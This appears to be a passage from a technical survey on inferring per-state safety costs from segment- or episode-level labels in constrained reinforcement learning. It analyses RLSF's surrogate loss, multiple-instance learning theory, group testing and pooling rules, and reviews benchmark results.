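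Doran and Ray (2016), in *Multiple-Instance Learning from Distributions*, describe the same difficulty with photographs. If spoons and forks always appear together, labels on whole pictures cannot show which object is the spoon. Their theory therefore requires every negative instance to appear in a negative bag with at least some fixed probability $\gamma > 0$. For trajectories, this means that at least a fraction $\gamma$ of each safe state's appearances must be in safe segments. For Ramp, that fraction is 20/65, or 31%, in the full data and zero without the 20 safe runs.

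Some safe states can never meet this condition with whole-run labels. If a car starts to slide on ice towards a wall it cannot avoid, the slide and the collision always appear in the same run. Blaming the slide does little harm, since the only way to avoid the collision is to avoid the slide. The ramp is different because the robot can cross it and continue safely.

Safe states are cleared more slowly when segments are longer. If each step is unsafe independently with probability $q$, a safe state in a segment of $k$ steps is cleared with probability $(1-q)^{k-1}$ each time it appears. With $q = 0.01$, this happens in about half of appearances in segments of 69 steps, but only about once in 23,000 appearances in segments of 1,000. Long segments can eventually clear the same states, but the amount of data needed grows exponentially with segment length.

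In most robot simulations, states are continuous and no exact state ever recurs. Without generalizing between states, a safe segment shows only that the states it contains are safe, and an unsafe segment of more than one step doesn't show which of its states are unsafe. A neural network addresses this by giving similar states similar costs. Whether it identifies the unsafe state depends on which states it treats as similar. If the network's inputs hardly distinguish a wet floor from a dry one, more labels will not help it tell them apart.

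### Erring towards blame or towards innocence

These rules correspond to two standard procedures for finding defective items in group testing, the theory behind pooled blood tests. COMP (combinatorial orthogonal matching pursuit) clears every item that appears in a negative test and declares all the others defective. DD (definite defectives) declares an item defective if it is the only uncleared item in some positive test, and treats all the others as non-defective.

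When the labels contain no mistakes, COMP blames every unsafe state and DD never blames a safe one. They disagree only about the undetermined states, so running both shows how much the labels leave undetermined. On the full robot data, both blame only the wet floor. Without the 20 safe runs over the ramp, COMP blames both the ramp and the wet floor, and DD blames neither. DD then finds no unsafe state in 45 unsafe runs, so it must have missed at least one.

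COMP is the more cautious choice for training a policy. Its costs are never lower than the true ones, so a policy that stays within the limit under COMP's costs also does so under the true costs, as long as it visits only states that the data contain. The drawback is over-penalisation, which can make a robot avoid a harmless ramp, for example. A compromise is to find the smallest set of unsafe states that explains every label, but in the reduced example this still leaves a tie between the ramp and the wet floor.

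Both procedures are fragile when labels contain mistakes. If the labeller marks one of the 45 wet-floor runs safe by mistake, both procedures rule out Wet floor as a cause, and no state is left to explain the other 44 unsafe labels. The exact likelihood still identifies the right state because it can fit the mistaken label as a rare exception. On the full data with that mistake, the best fit sets $p$ to 1/45, about 0.02, for Wet floor and to 1 for every other state.

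### Independent and dependent states

*A Note on Learning from Multiple-Instance Examples* (Blum and Kalai, 1998) gives the classic positive result on when learning from group labels is possible. It reduces learning from labeled groups of instances, called bags, to learning from single instances with one-sided label noise, where labels can be wrong for one class but not the other.

The basic method draws one state from each segment and gives it the segment's label. Only safe states can then get a wrong label. If all states are independent draws from the same distribution, every safe state has the same error rate, $1-(1-q)^{k-1}$. A method that tolerates random one-sided noise can therefore learn which states are unsafe. This requirement is mild in practice, because Diochnos, Sloan and Turán (2012) note that every problem known to be efficiently learnable from clean labels is also known to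 be efficiently learnable with this kind of noise.

Trajectories violate the independence assumption. In the robot's runs, the error rate would be 0% for Corridor and Hall, 45% for Dock and Goal, and 69% for Ramp. The errors are concentrated on states that tend to appear with the guilty state, where reliable labels matter most for learning.

Without independence, the problem can become computationally hard. *Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class* (Sabato and Tishby, 2012) describes a 1998 result by Auer and colleagues about rules that label an instance positive if each of its measurements lies within a certain range. If bags can come from any distribution, no algorithm can learn such rules efficiently for both large bags and many measurements unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most computer scientists doubt. This is a worst-case result, so it does not imply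 that an actual robot's trajectories are hard to learn from.

Sabato and Tishby also show that the amount of data needed to predict labels for whole bags grows slowly with bag size. Learning needs more data when the set of possible rules has a higher VC dimension, which is the largest number of examples that the rules can label in every possible way. If the rules for single instances have VC dimension $d$, the corresponding rules for bags of up to $r$ instances have a VC dimension of at most $2d\log_2(2er)$, or 16 if that is larger. Increasing segment length from 10 states to 500 only about doubles this bound, from $11.5d$ to $22.8d$.

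A model can predict segment labels perfectly and still blame the wrong state. Without the 20 safe runs over the ramp, "unsafe if the run crosses the ramp" and "unsafe if the run crosses the wet floor" make identical predictions. Sabato and Tishby give the extreme case, in which every bag contains both a positive and a negative instance. Every bag is then positive, so the labels cannot distinguish positive instances from negative ones. Doran and Ray's theory covers single instances and lets each bag have its own distribution, which suits trajectories better than Blum and Kalai's assumption. But it still requires safe states to appear in safe segments.

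### One label per episode

These results concern a fixed collection of bags. A reinforcement learner can choose what to try next, and Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, prove that one binary label per episode can be enough for it to find a good policy. They assume that the probability of a "good" label follows a logistic model,

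$$\Pr(\text{good}\mid\tau) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-w\cdot\phi(\tau)}},$$

where $\phi(\tau)$ is a list of features of the trajectory that the learner can calculate and $w$ is an unknown list of weights. In the simplest version, the features record which state and action occurred at each step, so each weight acts as the credit or blame for one of them.

Over $N$ episodes, the learner's total shortfall compared with the best policy grows roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{N}$, so the average shortfall per episode shrinks towards zero. The algorithm achieves this through optimism, which means trying policies that might turn out well given the data so far. In the robot's case, it would favour testing the ramp followed by the hall, the run needed to clear the ramp of blame. In a safety problem, however, the same exploration would also send the robot over the wet floor.

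The logistic assumption fits the any-unsafe-state rule poorly. One unsafe state has to change the label from almost certainly "good" to almost certainly "bad". This requires very large weights, and the bound on the shortfall includes a factor that can grow exponentially with their size. The theory also assumes a finite number of states and actions. The basic algorithm may take too long to run, and the efficient version needs further assumptions, including that the agent can explore every direction in feature space.

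### Totals instead of steps

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, compare outcome supervision, where the learner sees only the total reward of each trajectory, with process supervision, where it sees the reward of every step. They show that outcome supervision needs at most polynomially more data as trajectories get longer, provided that the data cover the relevant states and actions. Their method looks for a reward function whose sums along the trajectories come as close as possible to the observed totals. For $n$ trajectories of $H$ steps, the error in the predicted value of a policy $\pi$ is, up to a constant, at most

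$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of reward functions under consideration, which must include the true one, and the totals lie between 0 and 1. The coverage number $C$ is the largest ratio between how often $\pi$ takes an action in some state and how often the data do.

Surprisingly, coverage of single steps is enough. Suppose the data come from choosing at random between two actions at each of 20 steps. A policy that always picks the first action takes it only twice as often as it appears in the data, so $C = 2$. But the policy follows its complete sequence of 20 actions about a million times as often as that sequence appears in the data. Earlier analyses suggested that this second ratio would determine how much data outcome supervision needs. Using totals may still require a lot of data, because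 for a fixed error the bound on the amount of data grows with the cube of the length. This is an upper limit, though, and the actual need may be much smaller.

The theorem applies equally to costs, but it bounds the error in a policy's total cost, not in each state's cost. In the robot's data without the 20 safe runs over the ramp, putting a cost of 1 on the ramp gives every observed route the same total as putting it on the wet floor. Either choice therefore correctly predicts the cost of any mixture of those routes. The two choices give different totals for a policy that crosses the ramp and turns into the hall. The data never contain that turn, so $C$ is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee for that policy.

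Safety labels also contain less information than the numerical totals Jia and colleagues use, because a binary label shows only whether the total passed a limit. They extend the result to comparisons between pairs of trajectories under a standard model of noisy preferences, which suggests that exact totals are not essential. But the any-unsafe-state rule takes a maximum instead of a sum, so their proof does not apply directly.

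Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion for a case where coverage fails. He studies processes such as manufacturing, in which a final test judges the finished product. Each stage partly blurs the effect of earlier ones, so the evidence about a step fades exponentially with its distance from the end. In one example with 10,000 tested wafers, final tests can assess a stage about 47 steps back if each stage preserves 85% of the signal, and 72 steps back if each preserves 90%. Intermediate checks restart the decay, and spacing them equally is best when every stage blurs the signal equally. Emadi notes that the coverage number grows exponentially with length here, so Jia and colleagues' guarantee does not apply.

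Safety labels may have the same problem, depending on what the labeller judges. If the label depends only on how the run ended, an early mistake may have little effect on it. A labeller who watches the whole run and applies the any-unsafe-state rule will mark it unsafe whether the violation came at step 1 or step 500. Early steps are then no harder to judge from the label than late ones, although longer segments still make every step harder.

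## Giving every state the label of its segment

For an unsafe segment, the exact loss uses the probability that at least one state is unsafe, $1-\prod_t p_t$. RLSF, which Chirra and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in December 2024, replaces this with the probability that every state is unsafe, $\prod_t (1-p_t)$. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the resulting surrogate loss has a separate term for each state:

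$$L^{\text{sur}}_{\text{safe}} = -\sum_t \log p_t, \qquad L^{\text{sur}}_{\text{unsafe}} = -\sum_t \log(1-p_t).$$

The loss for safe segments is unchanged. In an unsafe segment, the loss now treats each state as if the labeller had individually marked it unsafe. Minimising the loss is therefore an ordinary classification task. RLSF splits the segments into states, gives each state the label of its segment, and trains a classifier on random batches of the labelled states.

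Many of these labels are wrong, but under the any-unsafe-state rule the only errors are safe states labeled unsafe. Chirra and colleagues expect that, with enough data, a classifier can tell safe states from unsafe ones, because safe states receive both labels while unsafe states are always labeled unsafe.

### Why the surrogate trains stably

For a state in an unsafe segment, the gradient of the surrogate loss with respect to the logit is $p_t$. The gradient of the exact loss is $r_t - (1-p_t)$, where $r_t$ is the posterior blame, and this equals $p_t$ when $r_t = 1$. The surrogate therefore treats every state in an unsafe segment as certainly to blame.

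This gradient depends only on the state's own $p$, and its size never exceeds 1. In an untrained network with every $p$ near 0.5, each state in an unsafe segment has a gradient of 0.5, whether the segment has 5 steps or 500. The gradient of the exact loss on 500 steps was about $10^{-151}$.

The method is stable because it ignores the other states in the segment, but ignoring them also removes the evidence that the ramp was not to blame. The table shows the gradients for one unsafe run, using the earlier partly trained model of the robot's runs. A positive gradient lowers $p$.

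| State | $p$ | Gradient of exact loss | Gradient of surrogate loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dock | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ramp | 0.9 | 0.022 | 0.9 |
| Wet floor | 0.2 | 0.176 | 0.2 |
| Goal | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The exact loss acts mainly on the wet floor, which is already the most likely culprit, while the surrogate acts most strongly on the states that the model rates as safe. Over all 100 runs, the surrogate's pushes on Ramp total 40.5 towards unsafe and 2 towards safe, so Ramp's $p$ falls, whereas it rose under the exact loss.

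### What the upper bound is worth

Chirra and colleagues justify the replacement by proving that the surrogate loss is never smaller than the exact loss. Their proof uses the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, but a shorter argument also works. If every state in a segment is unsafe, then at least one is, so the first event cannot be more probable than the second. A smaller probability has a larger negative logarithm, so the surrogate loss is at least as large as the exact loss on unsafe segments. Since the two losses are equal on safe segments, the surrogate is an upper bound overall.

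A low surrogate loss would thus guarantee a low exact loss. But the surrogate can approach zero only if no state appears in both safe and unsafe segments, which almost never happens with segments longer than one step. At the true answer for the robot, Dock has $p = 1$ and appears in 45 unsafe runs. Each appearance adds $-\log(1-1)$, which is infinite, to the surrogate loss, while the exact loss is zero. Minimising the surrogate therefore moves the estimates away from the true answer here.

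To find where it leads instead, suppose that a state appears $g$ times in safe segments and $b$ times in unsafe ones. Its share of the loss is $-g\log p - b\log(1-p)$. The derivative is zero when $g/p = b/(1-p)$, which gives

$$p = \frac{g}{g+b}.$$

The best fit for $p$ is the fraction of the state's appearances that were in safe segments. RLSF then gives the state a cost of 1 if $p$ is below one half and 0 otherwise.

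| State | Safe / all appearances | $p$ | Learned cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dock | 55 / 100 | 0.55 | 0 | 0 |
| Ramp | 20 / 65 | 0.31 | 1 | 0 |
| Corridor | 35 / 35 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wet floor | 0 / 45 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Hall | 55 / 55 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Goal | 55 / 100 | 0.55 | 0 | 0 |

RLSF would wrongly classify the ramp as unsafe, and collecting more runs in the same proportions would not change the result. The value 0.55 for Dock is the chance that a run containing Dock gets a safe label, so it depends on where the robot went afterwards. It doesn't mean that the dock has a 45% chance of being dangerous. Without the 20 safe runs over the ramp, the values for Dock and Goal would drop to 35/80, or 0.44, and RLSF would classify them as unsafe too. Every route would then have a learned cost of at least 2, and no policy could meet a cost limit of zero.

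The next table compares this fit with the true answer and with a model that gives every state a $p$ of 0.86. Because all the routes have four states, the last model predicts a 55% chance of safety for every run, whatever its route. The losses are averages per run.

| Fit | Exact loss | Surrogate loss |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | 0 | infinite |
| $p = 0.86$ for every state | 0.69 | 3.88 |
| Best fit to the surrogate | 0.89 | 1.78 |

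The two losses rank the three fits in opposite orders. Minimising the surrogate guarantees an exact loss of at most 1.78, but a model that predicts the overall share of safe runs every time achieves 0.69. The bound gets looser as segments get longer, because the surrogate adds a term for every state. If one step in a hundred is unsafe, independently of the others, and the model cannot distinguish one safe state from another, the lowest surrogate loss on 69-step segments is about 47 per segment. Predicting a 50% chance of safety for every segment would still give an exact loss of 0.69.

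The bound therefore gives little reason to trust the learned costs. The closed-form optimum is a better guide to when the surrogate works.

### Good rankings and a badly placed cut-off

Researchers in multiple-instance learning call this approach single-instance learning. Blum and Kalai's closely related method gives each segment's label to just one of its states. Single-instance learning had a bad reputation after its poor results in the field's founding study, on musk molecules. But *Supervised Versus Multiple Instance Learning* (Ray and Craven, 2005) found that no multiple-instance algorithm was best in every domain tested, and that in several domains an ordinary supervised algorithm beat all of them.

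Doran and Ray (2014) explain this in *Learning Instance Concepts from Multiple-Instance Data with Bags as Distributions*. Suppose at least a fraction $\gamma$ of each safe state's appearances are in safe segments. At the optimum, unsafe states then have $p = 0$ and safe states have $p \ge \gamma$, so every safe state ranks above every unsafe one, even if $\gamma$ is small. Separating the two groups requires a cut-off between 0 and $\gamma$, but $\gamma$ is usually unknown. For the robot, any cut-off between 0 and 0.31 would identify the wet floor alone.

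A model trained on bag labels can rank instances well but classify them poorly. In a simulation with $\gamma = 0.1$, Doran and Ray trained a standard linear classifier on instances with their bags' labels. With enough data, it ranked a random positive instance above a random negative one about 95% of the time, but it classified fewer than 50.2% of instances correctly no matter how much data it had. On 12 sets of labelled photographs, they found that single-instance learning did poorly on accuracy but matched the best of four specialised methods on ranking.

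A cut-off just above zero would make the surrogate equivalent to the group-testing procedure COMP. RLSF's cut-off of one half blames more states than COMP, including some that the labelling rule has already cleared, but it tolerates occasional mistakes by the labeller. The single mistaken label that makes COMP clear the wet floor would raise its $p$ only to 0.02, so RLSF would still blame it.

In slides on the method, Chirra and colleagues say it assumes that every safe state gets a safe label at least once. They add that only single-step labels guarantee this, although the method works with longer segments in practice. One safe label is enough for a correct ranking, but to pass the cut-off, a safe state must appear in safe segments at least as often as in unsafe ones. Ramp gets 20 safe labels but fails because it appears more often in unsafe segments.

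This condition is easier to meet when unsafe segments are rare. *Multi Instance Learning For Unbalanced Data* (Kozdoba, Moroshko and colleagues, 2018) derives the same optimum and shows that a cut-off of one half tolerates stronger links between innocent and guilty items as the ratio of negative to positive bags grows. If the robot's safe runs kept their present mix of routes, clearing the ramp would take about 124 safe runs to 45 unsafe ones. In the paper's photographs, images without a car outnumbered images with one by about 30 to 1. Safety data may have a far less favourable ratio early in training, when most runs can be unsafe.

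The condition also limits segment length. If steps are unsafe independently with probability $q$, a safe state in a segment of $k$ steps gets a safe label with probability $(1-q)^{k-1}$. This stays above one half only while $k$ is below about $1 + 0.69/q$. For $q = 0.01$, the limit is 69 steps, which is also the length at which a label carries the most information. Up to that length, longer segments give more information per label without causing false blame, but beyond it RLSF would blame every safe state. Results on real trajectories can be better or worse, because some safe states rarely occur near violations and others, like the ramp, often do.

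The classifier must also be flexible enough to represent the optimum. Kozdoba and colleagues built a dataset in which a straight line separated positive items from negative ones, but some negative items appeared in positive bags more often than other negative items did, so the best fit to the single-instance labels was not linear. A linear model had an average precision of 0.21, while a network with two hidden neurons scored 1, which means it ranked the items perfectly.

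They also compared single-instance training with a product loss of the same form as the exact likelihood. Each photograph was a bag of 144 overlapping patches, and the labels were 1,000 common words from captions. The product loss predicted the words for whole images slightly better, with a mean average precision of 0.30 against 0.26. Kozdoba and colleagues suspect this is because the training settings were originally tuned for the product loss. The scores do not cover individual patches, so they don't show which loss is better at finding the patches that match a word. The experiment is another example of a product loss training successfully on bags of moderate size.

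### The RLSF algorithm

RLSF requires the cost limit in advance. It starts with an untrained policy and an untrained classifier, then repeats the following steps.

1. The current policy acts in the simulator and produces a batch of trajectories with their rewards.
2. RLSF selects the trajectories that contain enough unfamiliar states and shows them to the evaluator.
3. The evaluator watches each selected trajectory and labels its segments. RLSF stores every state in a buffer with the label of its segment.
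4. The classifier, a neural network, trains on random batches from the buffer by minimising the surrogate loss.
5. The classifier assigns a cost of 0 or 1 to every state in the latest batch, including states in trajectories that the evaluator never saw.
6. PPO-Lagrangian updates the policy using the rewards and the learned costs.

PPO (proximal policy optimization) is a standard method for improving a policy in small steps. It makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected, and less likely if it turned out worse. Once an action's probability has changed by a set proportion, often 20%, changing it further in the same direction does not improve the training objective. This keeps the new policy close to the one that collected the data.

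The Lagrangian version trains two critics, one that predicts future reward and one that predicts future cost. It scores an action by how far its reward exceeded the first prediction, minus $\lambda$ times how far its cost exceeded the second. After each batch, it adjusts the price of cost:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\bar{C} - d)\big),$$

where $\bar{C}$ is the average learned cost per run, $d$ is the limit, and $\eta$ is a small step size. In seven of the benchmark tasks the limit is zero. Since the average cost cannot be negative, $\lambda$ then never falls, and it keeps rising for as long as the policy visits any state that the classifier blames. An innocent state with a learned cost of 1 raises the price just as a dangerous one does.

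The surrogate errs on the side of caution. If the labels are correct and the classifier reaches the optimum, every unsafe state has $p = 0$, so the learned cost is never below the true cost. Chirra and colleagues conclude that any policy that stays within the limit under the learned costs also stays within it under the true costs. Their analysis assumes that every state appears in the labelled data. A neural network trained on a sample of trajectories only approximates these conditions.

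Overestimated costs can persist because the policy determines which data the classifier gets next. If the classifier wrongly labels a state unsafe, the policy avoids it and stops producing the safe runs that would correct the error. If it wrongly labels a dangerous state safe, the policy keeps visiting that state, and new labels reveal the mistake. Chirra and colleagues suggest this as one reason why policies became too cautious with a smaller buffer of 100,000 steps, about two rounds of data. The other reason they suggest is that discarding old labels makes the classifier forget what it has learned.

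### Results with whole-episode labels

Chirra and colleagues tested RLSF with scripted labels on 11 benchmark tasks and three driving scenarios, using six random seeds per task. Only the seven tasks with whole-episode labels test whether RLSF can identify the unsafe states: Point Circle, Car Circle, Biased Pendulum, Blocked Swimmer, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. The Goal, Push and driving tasks had single-step labels, so each label already applied to a single state and the surrogate and exact losses were identical.

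Two of the compared methods learn from safety labels without estimating a cost for each state. SIM (self-imitation safe reinforcement learning) treats a run as good if it had a high reward and stayed within the cost limit. It trains the policy to visit the same states as good runs and avoid those of bad runs. SDM (safe distribution matching) does the same but sorts runs by safety alone and handles the reward separately. Both got labels for every run, around 10,000 runs, while RLSF got labels for a few thousand or fewer in these seven tasks.

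PPO-Lagrangian with the true costs served as a ceiling. The table reports its best run but averages the other methods over six seeds, so the gap between RLSF and the ceiling looks somewhat larger than it would if both were averaged. Each cell shows the total reward per run, followed by the percentage of steps that violated the constraint.

| Task | True costs (best run) | RLSF | SDM | SIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
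| Point Circle | 45.3 / 0.4% | 36.4 / 1.9% | 36.2 / 11.4% | 22.3 / 35.2% |
| Car Circle | 14.3 / 0.8% | 9.4 / 0.5% | 5.2 / 6.2% | 6.3 / 4.5% |
| HalfCheetah | 2,787 / 0.4% | 2,113 / 0.06% | 3,032 / 59.4% | 257 / 0% |

RLSF balanced reward and safety much better than either alternative. SDM earned more reward on HalfCheetah only by breaking the speed limit most of the time, and SIM kept to the limit by hardly running. RLSF earned 80% of the ceiling's reward on Point Circle, 65% on Car Circle and 76% on HalfCheetah. On the last two, it also had fewer violations than the policy trained with the true costs, as overestimated costs would produce. Point Circle doesn't fit this pattern, since RLSF earned less there and still broke the constraint more often, on about 9 of 500 steps. So despite the bound on the true cost, the policy did not meet the limit of zero.

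RLSF came closer to the ceiling on some other whole-episode tasks, earning 94% of the reward on Walker2d and 83% on Hopper, with violations on fewer than 0.3% of steps in both.

These results are good evidence that copying a whole-episode label to every state can work, even though up to 999 of 1,000 copies may be wrong. But in all seven tasks, a state is unsafe when one quantity, either a position or a speed, passes a fixed threshold. A network can learn such a rule from many episodes without seeing the same state twice. If it places the threshold slightly too low, HalfCheetah runs a little more slowly than it could, and the task remains feasible. In the driving scenarios, which combined speed, position and distance to other cars in a single cost, RLSF violated the constraints about as rarely as PPO-Lagrangian with the true costs and far less often than a policy trained on reward alone. However,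 the labels there covered single steps, so this result does not test blame assignment.

The experiments also don't show whether the surrogate assigns blame better than another loss would. Neither SIM nor SDM learns a cost per state, and the exact loss appeared only in the short gradient test.

### Later comparisons

Two groups reran RLSF in 2026 as a baseline for their own methods. On eight tasks, Low and colleagues compared it with TraCeS, which fits the label likelihood directly. The table shows average reward and total cost per run for four of the tasks, with a cost limit of 25.

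| Task | True costs (PPO-Lagrangian) | RLSF | TraCeS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle 1 | 46.6 / 21.5 | 41.9 / 1.6 | 43.2 / 16.2 |
| Car Circle 1 | 18.3 / 23.5 | 14.3 / 33.8 | 17.4 / 11.3 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,008 / 2.1 | 2,469 / 0.5 | 2,373 / 22.4 |
| Walker2d | 2,682 / 10.3 | 2,798 / 0.3 | 2,211 / 24.1 |

On five of the eight tasks, RLSF's average cost was below 6, far under the limit, which again suggests that it overestimated costs. TraCeS earned more reward on six tasks. RLSF earned more on the other two, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, despite its low costs, but it also used more labelled runs on them (about 15,200 against 5,700 on Walker2d).

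Both methods in this comparison got prefix labels every 20 steps under the cumulative-limit rule, not the labels RLSF was designed for. A high-cost stretch early in a run could therefore be labelled safe, and a harmless stretch was labelled unsafe if the total cost had already passed the limit. Copying these labels to individual states introduces errors in both classes, but the argument for RLSF depends on errors in only one. RLSF's results on Car Circle 1 also varied widely, with a standard deviation in cost of 41.7.

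*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) found a larger loss of reward. In its Goal task, RLSF earned a reward of 5.8, while PPO-Lagrangian with the true costs earned 23.5. RLSF's cost was 8.2, below the limit of 20. In Button, another navigation task with obstacles, RLSF earned −2.0 and PPO-Lagrangian earned 9.0. RLSF's cost there was 4.3, below the limit of 40. The gap in reward was much smaller on three running tasks, where RLSF earned about 80% as much as PPO-Lagrangian.

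Li and colleagues think the likely cause is that RLSF overestimates costs when it learns them from segments. Their explanation fits the optimum derived above, because a robot that briefly touches obstacles spends most of an unsafe segment in safe states. Chirra and colleagues had reached 94% of the ceiling on Point Goal with a label for every step.

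## Pooling state scores into a segment score

The surrogate loss treats each state of an unsafe segment separately, so it cannot use the fact that one bad state is enough to explain the label. Pooling instead compares the label with a single score for the whole segment. The model gives each state an unsafe score $u_t = 1 - p_t$ between 0 and 1, and a pooling rule combines these into the segment score $\hat{u}$. The loss is usually $-\log \hat{u}$ for an unsafe segment and $-\log(1-\hat{u})$ for a safe one. After training, the researcher discards the pooling rule and uses the state scores as costs.

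### Five rules on one segment

Suppose a segment has four states with unsafe scores 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1. Mean pooling averages them, and maximum pooling takes the highest. Noisy-or pooling computes $1-\prod_t(1-u_t)$, which is the exact likelihood term that Chirra and colleagues replaced with their surrogate. Attention pooling takes a weighted average, and a separate part of the network learns the weights. Softmax-weighted pooling is also a weighted average, but it calculates the weights from the scores themselves:

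$$\hat{u} = \sum_t w_t u_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{u_t/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\alpha}}.$$

The number $\alpha$ is called the temperature. As it approaches zero, the rule approaches the maximum, and as it grows, the rule approaches the mean.

| Pooling rule | Pooled score | Gradient to the 0.9 state | Gradient to each 0.1 state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Maximum | 0.90 | 1 | 0 |
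| Noisy-or | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.08 |
| Softmax-weighted, $\alpha = 1$ | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.13 |
| Softmax-weighted, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 0.90 | 1.01 | −0.002 |

The gradient here is the change in the pooled score per unit change in one state's score. Training raises each state's score after an unsafe label and lowers it after a safe label, in proportion to that state's gradient.

Mean pooling gives all four state scores the same gradient. It also penalises correct scores. If only the third state is unsafe, the correct scores are 0, 0, 1 and 0, but their mean of 0.25 fits an unsafe label worse than the current mean of 0.30. The loss can approach zero only if the model gives every state a score near 1. Maximum pooling has the opposite weakness, since a second violation in the same segment gets no gradient. Noisy-or and softmax-weighted pooling fall between the two.

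Attention pooling isn't in the table because its result depends on the learned weights. Equal weights give the mean. If the network puts only 3% of the weight on the third state, the pooled score drops to 0.12, which fits a safe label well even though the third state still has a score of 0.9.

### Evidence from sound recordings

Researchers who train models to detect sounds have the same problem, because listing the sounds in a clip is much easier than marking when each one starts and stops. In *A Comparison of Five Multiple Instance Learning Pooling Functions*, Wang, Li and Metze (2018) trained the same network with each of five pooling rules on about 50,000 ten-second clips of vehicles and warning sounds, then tested each version on 488 clips labeled with exact times. In the table, precision is the percentage of detections that were right, recall is the percentage of true events that the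 model found, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

| Pooling rule | F1 for naming the sounds in a clip | Precision for the right seconds | Recall for the right seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 45.3 | 49.0 | 27.7 |
| Mean | 50.0 | 36.0 | 48.5 |
| Attention | 49.2 | 36.8 | 44.2 |
| Exponential softmax | 48.5 | 38.2 | 48.6 |
| Linear softmax | 49.5 | 45.6 | 42.0 |

Four of the rules were almost equally good at identifying which sounds a clip contained, but they differed considerably in how well they located those sounds. Maximum pooling missed most of the seconds containing a sound. Mean, attention and exponential softmax pooling flagged many seconds without the sound, which is equivalent to wrongly blaming states. The exponential softmax is the softmax-weighted rule above with a temperature of 1.

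The linear softmax, which weights each score by the score itself, had the best balance. In the four-state example, it gives a pooled score of 0.70. After an unsafe label, it raises scores that are already above half the pooled score and lowers the rest, so the 0.9 would rise and the 0.1s would fall. When Wang and colleagues trained on two million clips, the linear softmax still had the lowest error rate for locating sounds, although three other rules had slightly higher F1 scores.

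They also saw attention pooling hide mistakes, as described above. In a clip with no bus, the network gave high bus scores to several frames but put most of the attention on other frames, so it still correctly labeled the clip "no bus".

The pooling rule can be learned instead of fixed. *Adaptive pooling operators for weakly labeled sound event detection* (2018) describes *auto-pool*, which can interpolate between minimum, mean and maximum pooling and is trained jointly with the rest of the model.

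### Right about the segment, wrong about the state

Noisy-or pooling can predict segment labels well while producing useless state scores. In *Comparing the Max and Noisy-Or Pooling Functions in Multiple Instance Learning*, Wang, Li and Metze (2018) trained a speech recogniser using only labels for which phonemes (basic speech sounds) each utterance contained. When the recogniser then had to produce the phonemes in order, its error rate was 41% with maximum pooling and 92% with noisy-or.

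One phoneme had a score of about 0.02 in each of an utterance's 130 frames. Noisy-or pools these scores into $1 - 0.98^{130} \approx 0.93$, so the network had almost fitted the label without locating the phoneme anywhere. A safety model could likewise give every state in a 130-step run a 2% probability of being unsafe, and the whole run a 93% probability. With a cut-off of one half, it would flag no individual state.

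The recogniser could do this because it read the whole utterance before scoring each frame, so each score could depend on the rest of the utterance. A model that sees only the current state has to give similar states similar scores in every segment, and training on the safe segments lowers those scores.

A model can also predict segment labels correctly by relying on the wrong feature. *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning* (Raff and Holt, 2023) describes a test for this. In the training data, every negative bag contains a conspicuous decoy, and every positive bag contains at least one truly positive item. In the test data, the decoy appears in the positive bags instead. The decoy is irrelevant under the any-unsafe-state rule, so moving it should not affect predictions. But a model that has learned "positive unless the decoy is present" will label every test bag incorrectly.

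Four popular neural-network designs did that. Their AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive bag above a random negative one, was 1.000 in training and 0.000 in the test. A fifth design failed to learn even the training data. An older network, mi-Net, which scores each item separately and takes the maximum, passed the test with an AUC of 1.000.

Suppose every safe run in a warehouse happens to pass a green sign. A model with this flaw could rate a run as safe because it passed the sign, even if it then crossed the wet floor.

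Raff and Holt point out that an unsound model can also pass the test. Single-instance learning, the approach behind RLSF, passed with an AUC of 0.998 even though it ignores the any-unsafe-state rule by design. mi-Net failed a second test, in which a bag was positive only if it contained two different kinds of item. Maximum pooling therefore suits the any-unsafe-state rule but not every other rule. The cumulative-limit rule needs a sum. Burnwal and colleagues add up the predicted costs along each trajectory and score a bag by the total for its trajectories.

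### Where the weights go

*Are Multiple Instance Learning Algorithms Learnable for Instances?* (Jang and Kwon, NeurIPS 2024) gives the most direct comparison of segment and state predictions. Jang and Kwon made bags of ten handwritten digits, with labels that depended on which digits appeared together. The table shows AUC for bags and for single digits.

| Method | Where the attention weights apply | Bags | Single digits |
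|---|---|---|---|
| TransMIL | Features | 0.96 | 0.54 |
| Attention MIL | Features | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| Additive MIL | Features | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Conjunctive MIL | Scores | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Features are the network's internal description of an item. The first two methods mix the features of all ten digits and then score the mixture, so training never requires a sensible score for any single digit. Conjunctive MIL scores each digit first and then takes a weighted combination of the scores. TransMIL classified bags best of the four methods but classified individual digits hardly better than chance.

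Jang and Kwon also offer proofs that conjunctive pooling can learn to classify single items and that pooling features cannot. The proofs treat the error on a bag as a weighted sum of the errors on its items, which does not hold in general under the any-unsafe-state rule, so the experiments are better evidence. Weighting finished scores isn't enough to classify items correctly, because the attention rule in the sound experiments also did this and still flagged many of the wrong seconds.

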